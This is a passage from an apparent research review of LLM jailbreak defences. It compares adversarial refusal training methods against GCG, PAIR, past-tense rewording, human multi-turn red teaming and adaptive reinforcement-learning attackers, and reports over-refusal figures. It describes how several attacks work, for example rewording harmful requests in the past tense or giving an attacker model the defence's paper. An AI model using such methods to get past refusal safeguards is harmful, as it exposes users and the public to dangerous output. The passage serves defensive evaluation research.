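| | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | None | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| | CAT | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 64.4 |
| | ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

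ReFAT reduced PAIR's success further than CAT did on all three models, and on two of them it cut PAIR's success by about the same proportion as GCG's. The shared-signal view predicts this pattern. ReFAT models also answered about as many harmless XSTest prompts as models with ordinary refusal training, so extra caution probably doesn't explain the lower success rates. But on Mistral, AutoDAN succeeded against the ReFAT model 28.5% of the time, compared with 21.1% for removing the refusal direction. If AutoDAN worked only by weakening that direction, it should not succeed more often than removing it altogether.

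Yu and colleagues found GCG prompts that still worked after training by pushing Llama 3 to answer in Italian or in slang. They had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied language. The developer's choice of examples therefore still limits the method, even though the training uses no attacks.

Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce ReFAT's results, and ReFAT had no official code. They instead tested DeepRefusal, which, like ReFAT, removes the refusal direction. It does so at random layers and token positions while training the model to keep refusing. They also built their own method, fail-closed alignment, which finds a refusal direction, removes it and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds another direction and repeats the training with both removed, and so on for ten rounds. The aim is to give the model several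 independent ways to refuse.

The table shows averages over their five models. FlipAttack changes the order of the words in a request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | FlipAttack | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 23.9% | 39.4% | 92.4% |
| CAT | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.3% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 2.0% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 61.2% |
| DeepRefusal | 6.3% | 10.9% | 0.5% | 59.6% |
| Fail-closed | 1.7% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 79.6% |

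Training deeper in the network seems to narrow the gap between the two families. CAT reduced GCG's success by 86% and PAIR's by 26%. LAT reduced them by 95% and 61%, and fail-closed alignment by 96% and 90%. PAIR was still the strongest attack against LAT on all five models. FlipAttack's failure is also evidence against the wording explanation, because the attack scrambles the request and the models had trained mostly on plainly worded ones.

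It is hard to know how much of LAT's gain is real resistance, because LAT can also make models refuse harmless prompts. On Llama 2, it reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered from 72% to 10%. On Llama 3, Coalson and Hong measured a share of 60% after LAT, while Yu and colleagues measured 98%. Coalson and Hong matched keywords on 50 prompts, and Yu and colleagues used judge models on 100, which may explain part of the difference. All five models answered more harmless prompts after fail-closed alignment than after LAT, though the shares on Gemma 2 9B were close (76% and 74%). But on Gemma 2 9B, FlipAttack succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fail-closed version and never against the LAT version.

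Coalson and Hong's measurements may explain why attacks that weaken a common signal can still need different defences. All six attacks they tested weakened the usual refusal direction, one of them by 83%. In their fail-closed version of Llama 3, GCG weakened each of the first five directions found during training by 10–15%, while PAIR and AutoDAN weakened the first two by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%. A model that depends on the first two directions would therefore be more exposed to PAIR than to GCG. Removing all ten directions from the fail-closed model raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0% to 1%, but the rate rose to 97% in a variant whose training removed only the newest direction each time.

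*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, relies even less on known attacks. Its method starts from the model's activations on harmful requests that it refuses, then extrapolates along directions found without any jailbreak examples to simulate the activations a successful jailbreak might produce. An outer training step trains a separate steering component to push those simulated activations back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. The component acts while the model is answering, and the model itself is not retrained.

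In tests of the method on three language models and six well-known jailbreak families, attack success was mostly below 5%. The simulated states also covered more of the space occupied by real jailbreaks as training went on, which supports the idea that training on internal states can prepare a model for attacks it hasn't seen. However, one family could still have succeeded much more often than the rest, and a tester would want to know which one.

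### One training family against three

*AttentionSwitch* (November 2026) has the strongest published evidence for a shared mechanism. Its defence leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns to turn the output of 20% of the attention heads up or down, depending on the prompt. The standard version trains on five plain harmful requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five GCG prompts. Its average rejection rate was 96.6%, compared with 96.4% for a version trained only on plain requests, 97.2% for one trained only on GCG and 98.3% for one trained only on human-written jailbreaks.

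These averages cover nine sets of 235 prompts, and gradient-based token attacks dominate them. They supply six of the nine sets, while PAIR, the only rewriting attack, supplies one. The models also rejected 71.2% of the prompts before any defence, which leaves less room for the training methods to differ. Separating the families gives a clearer picture. These are rejection rates, averaged over the five models:

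| Training | GCG | Human-written | PAIR | All nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 57.2% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Plain requests only | 95.6% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| GCG only | 98.1% | 93.7% | 92.3% | 97.2% |
| Human-written only | 97.5% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 98.3% |

A lot of robustness still carries over here. Even the version trained only on GCG rejected most PAIR prompts, and over-refusal rose only slightly, from 8.6% to 11.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The familiar pattern remains on a smaller scale, since human-written jailbreaks and PAIR were the two most successful attacks against the GCG-trained version on four of the five models. On DeepSeek 7B, the GCG-trained version failed to reject 16.6% of PAIR prompts but only 3.0% of GCG prompts, a gap that can't be seen in the overall average.

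The test prompts also seem to be ones that the attacks had made against the undefended models. The undefended rejection rates for GCG and PAIR are identical in this test and in a separate one where the attacks adapt to the defence. In that separate test, GCG optimised its suffixes directly against the defended model, and PAIR revised its prompts using the defended model's replies. The researchers ran it on the version trained on plain requests:

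| Model | GCG, existing prompts | GCG, adapted | PAIR, existing prompts | PAIR, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 92.8% | 71.5% | 84.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 94.5% | 87.7% | 89.4% | 75.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 95.3% | 90.2% | 99.2% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 89.4% |

Adapting the attacks to the defence raised PAIR's average success from 6.2% to 18.5% and GCG's from 4.4% to 11.1%. The defence still reduced the success of both adapted attacks by about 64% compared with the undefended models, although its training contained neither attack. On average, then, it protected about equally well against suffixes and rewrites, as the shared-signal view predicts. But the reduction varied widely between models. On Llama 3.1 it was 82% for GCG and 24% for PAIR, while on DeepSeek it was 32% for GCG and 55% for PAIR.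 The adapted attacks were run only on the version trained on plain requests, so the near-equal averages for training on GCG or human-written jailbreaks alone come from prompts that were not adapted to the defence.

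## What do suites of published attacks miss?

PAIR succeeded against the *AttentionSwitch* defence three times as often when it could adapt its prompts to the defended model as when testers reused existing prompts. A suite of published attacks falls between these two tests, because its attacks may search against the new model but nobody has redesigned them for it. Researchers looking for what such suites miss have hired people to attack the model, made trivial changes of wording, and built attacks for the particular defence. All three methods produced many more harmful answers than the published attacks did, but only one of the studies included R2D2, so most of the evidence concerns other defences.

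### People against six automated attacks

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red teamers attack four defended models. The red teamers worked with Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, and most had already tested at least three leading models before their release. They used an ordinary chat interface with no limit on turns and could choose among three settings for how random the answers were, but they could not see the model's parameters or probabilities.

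The test used the 240 HarmBench test behaviours that do not involve copyright. For each one, a red teamer had up to 30 minutes and rated the result as a failure, a partial success or a full success. After a partial success, a second person started from scratch without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer then checked each claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried, and a second reviewer checked that attempt. Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the remaining answers using HarmBench's instructions, and dropped any that it did not accept.

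Three of the defences were open and built on Llama 3 8B: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT) and DERTA, which teaches a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on these three, using HarmBench's default settings. All six put the whole attack into one prompt. GPTFuzzer, the only one not covered so far, varies handwritten templates. The table gives success rates in per cent.

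| Attack | Circuit breakers | LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, usually over several turns | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 |
| Union of the six automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2 | 0.0 | 23.8 |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 |
| Zero-shot | 1.7 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| AutoDAN | 0.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.8 | 0.0 | 34.2 |

This suite is fairly varied, since it contains suffix attacks, template attacks and prompts written by another model. But against circuit breakers it succeeded on only 20 behaviours, while people succeeded on 124. It was also a poor guide to how the defences compare. Circuit breakers and LAT look about equally strong against the automated attacks, but people succeeded on 57 more behaviours against LAT than against circuit breakers.

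The fourth defence, CYGNET, is a closed product from Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breaking. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, but Li and colleagues' red teamers reached 70.4%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two groups may have used different system prompts.

Li and colleagues also asked the red teamers what had worked. One tactic that often succeeded against CYGNET almost never worked on LAT, so the red teamers switched to other tactics. PAIR can also revise its prompts, but it can't switch to a different kind of attack. Several red teamers said the defended models were too cautious for ordinary use, so over-refusal may account for some of the automated attacks' low success rates.

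### Judges, attempts and turns

The human attacks differed from the automated ones in several ways besides having a person behind them.

The judging probably understated the human red teamers' success relative to that of the automated attacks. GPT-4o screened the automated attacks first, and a person then checked the answers it flagged. People found no harmful answers in a sample of 100 that it had marked harmless, so the screening probably missed few successes. For the human attacks, GPT-4o came last and could only remove successes. Against circuit breakers, it accepted 88.4% of the successes that reviewers had approved. Without that filter, the human success rate would have been about 58% instead of 51.7%.

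The number of attempts is harder to assess. If the first person clearly failed, work on that behaviour ended, so most behaviours had fewer than three people working on them. But one person could send any number of messages and start over repeatedly within 30 minutes, while each automated attack ran for a fixed number of steps.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated attacks that work over several turns. When all five had the same limits on turns, retries, total messages and strategies tried, their ranking changed substantially and some lost much of their advantage. So when two attacks have different budgets, part of the gap between their scores comes from how much searching each was allowed to do. Changing the judge altered the ranking again. Published attacks can also be made stronger. When Zhang and colleagues combined the best parts of two of the attacks,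 the result beat both originals on 19 of 21 models.

The third difference is that people could hold a conversation. About 92% of their successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but nobody asked them to try using only one, so this doesn't show that the extra turns were necessary. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether they were, using the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues released. They put the person's side of each conversation into a single prompt, in three fixed formats, and sent it to four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The single prompts succeeded 70.6–95.9% of the time, up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations replayed on the same models.

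Some of that gain may come from extra tries, because Ha and colleagues also scored each conversation by the best of its three formats. None of the four models had any of the special defences. Still, the result suggests that a conversation is not essential once someone has found the right words, though the red teamers may have needed the conversation to find them.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of harmful conversations, compares them with single prompts that an attack model generated for the same harmful aims. The conversations' advantage over the single prompts grew with the number of turns. Some of that growth may be an artifact of the comparison, which grouped the conversations by how many turns each had needed to succeed.

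An attacker can also learn from the model's replies without holding a conversation. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li let a language model attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the earlier replies and could change its approach, but the defending model had no memory of earlier messages. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round, so a test that stopped there would have made the defence look almost perfect.

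Li and colleagues' study has two other limits as evidence about adversarial training. They did not have people attack Llama 3 8B without a defence, so we don't know how much each defence reduced the human success rate. To avoid rewarding overfitting, they also left out defences trained against one particular attack, citing HarmBench's adversarial training as the example. This was sensible, because their suite included GCG and a model trained on GCG would have had an unfair advantage, but it kept R2D2 out of the test. Published attacks had already exposed a serious weakness in R2D2, with TAP succeeding on three quarters of the standard behaviours, so the human results matter more for models that resist every published attack.

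### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, did include R2D2. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as questions about the past. The rewording model saw nothing of the target's replies. It produced up to 20 versions of each request, and an attack counted as successful if at least one got a harmful answer. The researchers repeated the experiment with the future tense and used three judges. These are the success rates against R2D2, in per cent:

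| Request | GPT-4 as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 21 | 34 |
| Past tense | 98 | 56 | 79 |
| Future tense | 94 | 65 | 87 |

The measured success rate of the past-tense attack varies by more than 40 points depending on the judge, which is larger than many of the differences between defences in this literature. But even under the strictest judge, the success rate more than doubled.

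Other models besides R2D2 also failed this test. According to the GPT-4 judge, rewording requests in the past tense raised attack success from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the Llama judge, the past-tense rates were 65% and 25%, respectively. Repeated attempts alone can't explain these increases, because a single rewording worked on 57% of behaviours against GPT-4o.

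The past tense worked better than the future tense on every model other than R2D2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest this may be because models treat questions about history as harmless. On R2D2, two of the three judges found the future tense more effective, so the tense may matter less for that model than the change from a command to a question. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that R2D2 refused some harmless commands but agreed when asked politely, and many JailbreakBench requests are commands. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by turning the requests into questions in the present tense.

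In HarmBench, the zero-shot attack also used no feedback from R2D2, and it succeeded only 7.2% of the time. The tests differ in their requests, judges and number of attempts, so the gap can't be measured precisely, but it is a reason not to use one weak rewriting attack to represent all rewriting attacks.

### Training a known attack away

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested whether training on past-tense requests could fix the weakness. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested the model on the other 50 requests. To limit over-refusal, they mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

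| Share of refusal examples in the training data | Past-tense attack succeeds (GPT-4 judge) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With 5% refusal examples, the attack stopped working, but the model began refusing about one in five harmless requests. With 2%, the attack's success fell by two thirds and over-refusal rose by only three points.

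Like running GCG against R2D2 on new behaviours, this test held out requests but not the attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not rerun the future-tense attack, or try any other rewriting attack, on the fine-tuned models. The models might have learned to refuse only questions about the past, or they might have become more cautious in general.

The experiment also shows how an attack can stop being a useful test of transfer. As far as outsiders could tell, the past-tense attack was held out for GPT-3.5 Turbo before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples made it part of the training family. The 0% is a real improvement against that attack, but a developer could not cite it as evidence that the model resists attacks that were not in its training.

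Outside testers usually can't tell whether a developer has trained a model on a published attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion released their code and successful prompts, so any developer could have added them to a later model's training data. They suspect that developers patch known attacks, because GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1% against GPT-4o. The drop may have another cause, since suffixes copied from one model often fail on another anyway.

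An attack can stop being held out even if nobody deliberately trains on it. A developer who runs a suite, changes the training in response and runs the suite again has begun to fit the model to it. Published prompts may also end up in general training data. Human attacks can stop being held out in the same ways once someone records them. Li and colleagues released their conversations to help others build stronger defences, and a model trained on those conversations must be tested on new ones.

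Whether an attack is held out depends on the date as well as the model. The past-tense attack is clearly held out for R2D2, because the training used only GCG suffixes and its procedure is public. For a commercial model released in 2026, the same attack is a useful check that a known weakness has been fixed, but it provides little evidence about new weaknesses unless the developer discloses what went into training.

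### Attacks built for the defence

Developers can prepare for any attack on a list, so Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should design attacks for the specific defence they are testing. In October 2025 they reported doing this for 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

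Only two of the 12 defences, circuit breakers and RPO, target jailbreaks. RPO adds protective text to the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The other ten defences address prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. R2D2 was not among the 12.

The automated attacks share a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores how well they work, selects the most promising and updates its method before the next round. For circuit breakers, the proposer was a language model without safety training, and the attack went as follows:

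1. The attacking model received the section of the defence's paper that explains its method, along with a harmful behaviour.
2. It sent a prompt to the defended model and saw the answer and a score. The score combined HarmBench's judge with a measure of how likely the defended model was to produce a chosen harmful text.
3. It revised the prompt, for five rounds in all, and the best round counted.
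4. After 32 such sessions for each behaviour, reinforcement learning adjusted the attacking model's parameters to favour what had worked.

This attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench behaviours tried against circuit breakers. A similar one reached 98% against RPO, and a gradient attack reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to exploit the scoring. In one case, repeating a phrase many times raised the attacker's score without showing any real weakness.

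In Li and colleagues' test of circuit breakers, six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3% of HarmBench behaviours, and human attackers succeeded on 51.7%. In Nasr and colleagues' test, an attack built for the defence succeeded on 100%. The two groups may have used different behaviours and judges, so the size of the increases is uncertain, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a rise from 8.3% to 100%.

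The study also included a public competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare participants with an automated search, at least one participant always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This supports the view that people find things that automated attacks miss, but all the scenarios involved prompt injection, so the results aren't direct evidence about refusal models. The comparison was also between up to several hundred people and one run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

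### Training on fixed attacks and training in the loop

Nasr and colleagues draw on image classifier research to argue that training on a fixed set of attacks fails once attackers adapt. They say only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has given meaningful robustness, and only within "the space of attacks used during optimization".

By this account, R2D2 had the right kind of training but should be protected only against suffix attacks. TAP's high success rate fits this, as does an experiment in *MIXAT*, where training on attacks generated once beforehand protected Llama 3 8B much less than training on attacks updated as the model changed. Protection may extend further than this account predicts, though. MixAT training used no handwritten templates, yet it made them nearly useless against Zephyr. However, those were published templates, and an attacker who redesigned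 them for the trained model might have done better.

LAT, one of the defences that Li and colleagues tested, also searches for new attacks as the model changes, but these attacks alter the model's internal states instead of the prompt. The six published attacks together succeeded against LAT on only 10.0% of behaviours, even though none of them alters internal states. People succeeded on 75.4%. Neither Li and colleagues nor Nasr and colleagues tested a refusal model that, like R2D2, was trained on attack prompts found during training.

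The two groups also disagree about what circuit breakers were trained on. Li and colleagues call the defence "attack-agnostic", meaning that its developers did not fit it to any particular attack. Nasr and colleagues classify it as a defence trained against existing attacks. Whether GCG or PAIR counts as held out for circuit breakers depends on who is right, so a tester should check the training data rather than rely on either group's label.

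### A defence that mostly held

In a follow-up, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested whether training on fixed prompts must fail. They used five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. For each model, they collected about 100 pairs of prompts before training and did not update them. Each pair contained a plain harmful request and a rewritten version, mostly from PAIR, that had worked on the undefended model.

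One study compared two ways of training a model on pairs of requests, each a plain request and a rewritten version of it. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to answer the rewritten request the way the original model answered the plain one, which is usually with a refusal. Activation consistency training (ACT) doesn't train on the answer. It trains the model so that its internal activations on the rewritten request match those on the plain request over roughly the last six tokens before the answer begins, which are the same in every prompt.

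Shah and colleagues first tested the models on fixed prompts for new behaviours. They then used reinforcement learning, as Nasr and colleagues had, to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Each attacker was trained on 15 behaviours and had 40 attempts at each test behaviour. It succeeded on a behaviour if at least one attempt worked. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | No defence, fixed | No defence, adaptive | BCT, fixed | BCT, adaptive | ACT, fixed | ACT, adaptive |
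|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.2 | 94 | 0.0 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 100 | 18.4 | 30 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 97 | 0.0 | 15 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2 | 100 | 51.0 | 36 | 2.4 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5 | 88 | 14.3 | 57 | 11.2 | 33 |

On Gemma, BCT and ACT both seem to work well against the fixed prompts, and about equally so, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 57% of behaviours against BCT and 33% against ACT. On Phi-4, BCT looked perfect on the fixed prompts but not against the adaptive attacker. ACT trained only on fixed prompts, yet it held the adaptive attacker to 0% or 1% on three of the five models, which counts against a rule that such training always fails.

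The attacker was weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues used, which limits what this result shows. It was an open model with 7 billion parameters, and at test time it ran eight sessions per behaviour, a quarter of the number in the earlier attack. It also started from PAIR-style examples, the family of attacks the defences had trained on. Shah and colleagues ran no suffix attacks and warn that an attacker with access to the gradients might get through. The results apply to rewriting attacks of this strength and don't show whether the defences transfer to other families.

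The table also shows that an adaptive attack isn't always the strongest one available. Against BCT on Qwen3 1.7B, the fixed prompts succeeded on 51% of behaviours and the adaptive attacker on 36%, so a tester who ran only the adaptive attack would have overestimated the defence.

ACT worked much less well when Shah and colleagues applied it to prompt injection. On Qwen3 8B, fixed injections succeeded 0.7% of the time, but an adaptive attacker succeeded 59.3% of the time. The researchers also found that ACT's jailbreak training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 points. Neither MMLU nor MT-Bench measures over-refusal, and over-refusal may explain part of the protection.

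### Cost, repeatability and realistic attackers

Few researchers test with people, mainly because of the expense. Li and colleagues estimate that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. If three people each spend half an hour on each of 240 behaviours, attacking a single defence could take up to 360 hours, not counting review. They add that a comparison at equal cost might give different results. But some of what the published suites missed took little effort to find. The past-tense attack needs at most 20 rewordings by an old model, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence spend at least some time trying to break it by hand.

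Results from human red teamers are also hard to reproduce. Li and colleagues used at least six red teamers for each defence, but the group changed and its members' skills varied. Nasr and colleagues report that results from their automated search also varied a lot from run to run. Two laboratories can expect similar results from a benchmark with fixed prompts. Testers could make human attacks repeatable by recording the conversations and replaying them, but replayed conversations do not adapt to the new model's replies, and once they are public they may no longer be held out.

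The harder dispute is about which attackers a test should represent. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They argue that a defence that breaks after a day on a GPU cluster should not count as secure. A developer might reply that ordinary users have no such cluster. The score in the circuit-breaker attack also relied on the model's probabilities for a chosen text, which a chat user can't see. Someone with the model's parameters can see them, but could instead remove the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, and would not need a jailbreak.

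This reply is more convincing for the gradient and reinforcement-learning attacks than for the human ones. Li and colleagues' red teamers had only a chat window, and their average successful attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence. They also had to cover 240 behaviours, whereas a real attacker usually wants only a few and can spend far longer on each. Limiting how many messages a user may send could increase the effort required, and Li and colleagues suggest that future defences try this. But once one attacker succeeds, they can publish the result, and others can reuse it with almost no effort.

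## How should results from several attack families be counted?

A test with several attacks gives a success rate for each one, but readers usually want a single number. Testers can average the rates, take the highest, or count the behaviours on which at least one attack succeeded. In one set of published results, R2D2 is slightly ahead of PAP-AT on the average, behind it on the highest rate, and level with it on the count.

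### Mean, worst case and union

*MIXAT* tested versions of Zephyr 7B on 40 behaviours, using plain requests and six attacks. The mean and worst case below are calculated from the paper's seven columns of results, while the paper reports the union rate directly. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Mean | Worst case | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 100.0 (human templates) | 100.0 |
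| R2D2 | 21.1 | 65.0 (PAP) | 77.5 |
| PAP-AT | 22.1 | 57.5 (human templates) | 77.5 |
| CAT | 20.0 | 42.5 (TAP and PAIR) | 70.0 |
| MixAT | 2.5 | 12.5 (GCG) | 15.0 |
| MixAT + GCG | 2.1 | 5.0 (PAIR) | 7.5 |

Someone who tried every attack in the suite against R2D2 would get a harmful answer on 31 of the 40 behaviours, even though a developer reporting the mean could write that attacks succeed about a fifth of the time.

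The three rules describe different attackers. The mean fits an attacker who picks an attack at random, and the worst case fits one who finds the best attack and uses it for every request. The union rate fits an attacker who keeps trying attacks until one works. Real attackers can usually keep trying, so the union rate is the best single number for a claim about security.

The union rate U has simple bounds. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the success rates of the separate attacks, then

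max pᵢ ≤ U ≤ min(100%, p₁ + p₂ + …)

The union U equals the lower bound if every other attack succeeds only on behaviours where the best one does, and the upper bound if no two attacks succeed on the same behaviour. Against MixAT, GCG succeeded on five behaviours and the templates on two, so the union had to be between five and seven. It was six, so GCG and the templates overlapped on exactly one behaviour.

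For R2D2, the bounds of 65% and 100% are too wide to be useful. If the attacks had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, or 87%, of behaviours. The actual figure was lower, at 77.5%, so the attacks tended to succeed on the same behaviours. Readers can't work out this overlap from each attack's success rate alone, so testers should publish the result for every behaviour and attack.

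The training attack should not count towards a transfer claim, because including it lowers the mean attack success rate and makes the model look more robust. Excluding GCG raises R2D2's mean from 21.1% to 24.6%, and excluding PAP raises PAP-AT's from 22.1% to 25.4%. The union, meaning the share of behaviours on which at least one attack succeeds, barely changes. R2D2's stays at 77.5% because GCG never succeeded against it. PAP succeeded on one behaviour against PAP-AT, so that model's held-out union is 77.5% if another attack also succeeded on that behaviour, and 75% if not.

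### The mix of attacks

The mean also depends on how many attacks of each kind the suite contains, as the comparison of R2D2 with Llama 2 showed. If the *MIXAT* suite had included HarmBench's six other suffix attacks and each had failed completely, R2D2's mean would have dropped from 21.1% to 11.3%, while the worst case and the union would have stayed the same.

Averaging within each family before averaging across families removes this problem but creates another. Suppose PAP, TAP and PAIR count as one family, AutoDAN and the human templates as a second, and GCG as a third, with plain requests left out. R2D2 then scores 18.5% and PAP-AT 30.8%, although their ordinary means are almost equal. The change comes from GCG, which now carries a third of the weight instead of a seventh. No weighting is neutral, which is a good reason to show each family's rate instead of relying on an average.

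Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, show the same effect in a much larger suite. Their defence inserts punctuation marks into the user's prompt, without changing the model, to break up the exact wording that many attacks depend on. They tested 33 open models with plain requests and 22 attacks from seven families. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (no compliance) to 10 (full compliance).

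The average score fell from 6.65 to 4.48, but the drop varied widely between attacks. The median fell from 9 to 2 for a cipher attack and from 9 to 3 for one that cites authorities, but only from 10 to 8 for a random-search attack that optimises a suffix. The defence would therefore look stronger in a suite built around ciphers than in one built around optimised suffixes. Plain requests and a multilingual attack had medians of 4 or less even without a defence, so including more attacks like them would lower any model's average. Reš and colleagues warn that aggregate rates mix up the quality of the defence with the composition of the benchmark.

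With a graded score, evaluators must also choose between reporting the average and the share of answers above some threshold. Reš and colleagues compared their method with RA-LLM, which randomly drops parts of the prompt, and Goal Prioritization, which instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness. Both lowered the average score, from 6.65 without a defence to 5.52 and 5.98 respectively. But both did slightly worse than no defence on the share of answers scoring 8 or more, which rose from 49.8% to 52.7% and 54.8%.

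### Why two tests of R2D2 disagree

Even the rate for a single attack can differ greatly between tests, as it did when Mazeika and colleagues and Dékány and colleagues each attacked R2D2. The middle column leaves out HarmBench's copyright behaviours, which *MIXAT* did not use. Rates are in per cent.

| Attack on R2D2 | HarmBench, all 400 | HarmBench, 300 without copyright | *MIXAT*, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
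| PAIR | 48.0 | 60.7 | 7.5 |
| TAP | 60.8 | 77.0 | 15.0 |
| PAP | 24.3 | 28.5 | 65.0 |
| Human templates | 13.6 | 15.5 | 45.0 |

The choice of behaviours does not explain the low rates for PAIR and TAP. Leaving out the copyright behaviours widens the gap, and in HarmBench both attacks succeeded on more than half of the standard behaviours and more than half of the contextual ones.

For PAP, most of the difference comes from counting prompts in one test and behaviours in the other. As with the union, if an attack sends K prompts per behaviour and they succeed at an average rate a, the share of behaviours with at least one success lies between a and K × a, up to 100%. HarmBench's five prompts succeed at an average rate of 28.5%, so that share could be anywhere from 28.5% to 100%, and 65% is well within that range.

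The case of templates is less clear, but Dékány and colleagues probably used more of them than HarmBench did to reach 45% in *MIXAT*, though their list of attack settings has no entry for templates. HarmBench's published rates fit five templates per behaviour, because the rates for open models on the 100 copyright behaviours are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points. With an average success rate of 15.5% across all behaviours, five templates could reach at most 77.5%. However, few of the 40 requests in *MIXAT* can have been contextual, because R2D2 carried out only three of them when they were asked plainly, compared with almost half of HarmBench's contextual behaviours. On standard behaviours the average template succeeded 5.2% of the time, so five templates could reach at most 26%.

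PAIR and TAP are harder to explain, because HarmBench seems to score one final prompt per behaviour for each of them. Counting prompts and counting behaviours then give the same result. The other parts of the set-up compare as follows:

- **Attacker model.** Both groups used Mixtral 8x7B.
- **Final judge.** *MIXAT* lists HarmBench's own classifier, so the judge probably did not differ.
- **Judge inside the search.** HarmBench used Mixtral here too. *MIXAT* used GPT-4o to guide PAIR and showed it at most 150 tokens of each answer. A better judge should help the attack, but short excerpts might not.
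- **Precision.** *MIXAT* compressed models to 4 bits per parameter. On a CAT version of Zephyr, this lowered PAIR's success from 75% to 65% and raised TAP's from 52.5% to 55%. Effects of that size are far too small.
- **Chat template.** This is the fixed text that marks where the user's message begins and ends. R2D2 is unusually sensitive to it. Adding the template lowered its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 56.1% to 47.8%, while undefended Zephyr only went from 56.2% to 55.6%. Neither group compared attacks with and without the template, so it remains a candidate.

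The searches themselves may have gone badly. PAIR had high success on XSTest's harmful requests, so the attacker, the precision and the template don't make R2D2 resistant to PAIR in general. Like PAIR, TAP did worse than borrowed prompts. It worked on 15% of the HarmBench behaviours when run directly on R2D2, while prompts written against undefended Zephyr worked on 25%.

PAIR and TAP most likely underperformed in this one test, but the reason is still unknown. An unlucky run, the chat template and the judge inside the search could each have contributed. Repeating the attacks with several random seeds, with and without the template, would narrow down the cause.

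The disagreement affects the three counting rules unequally. Replacing the two doubtful rates with HarmBench's 60.7% and 77.0% would raise R2D2's mean from 21.1% to about 37.5%, much worse than PAP-AT's, and its worst case from 65% to 77%. The union would still be at least 77%, close to the 77.5% already published. This calculation is rough because it combines two sets of behaviours, but it shows how the union can change little after a failed attack run when other attacks cover the same behaviours.

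### How much 40 behaviours can show

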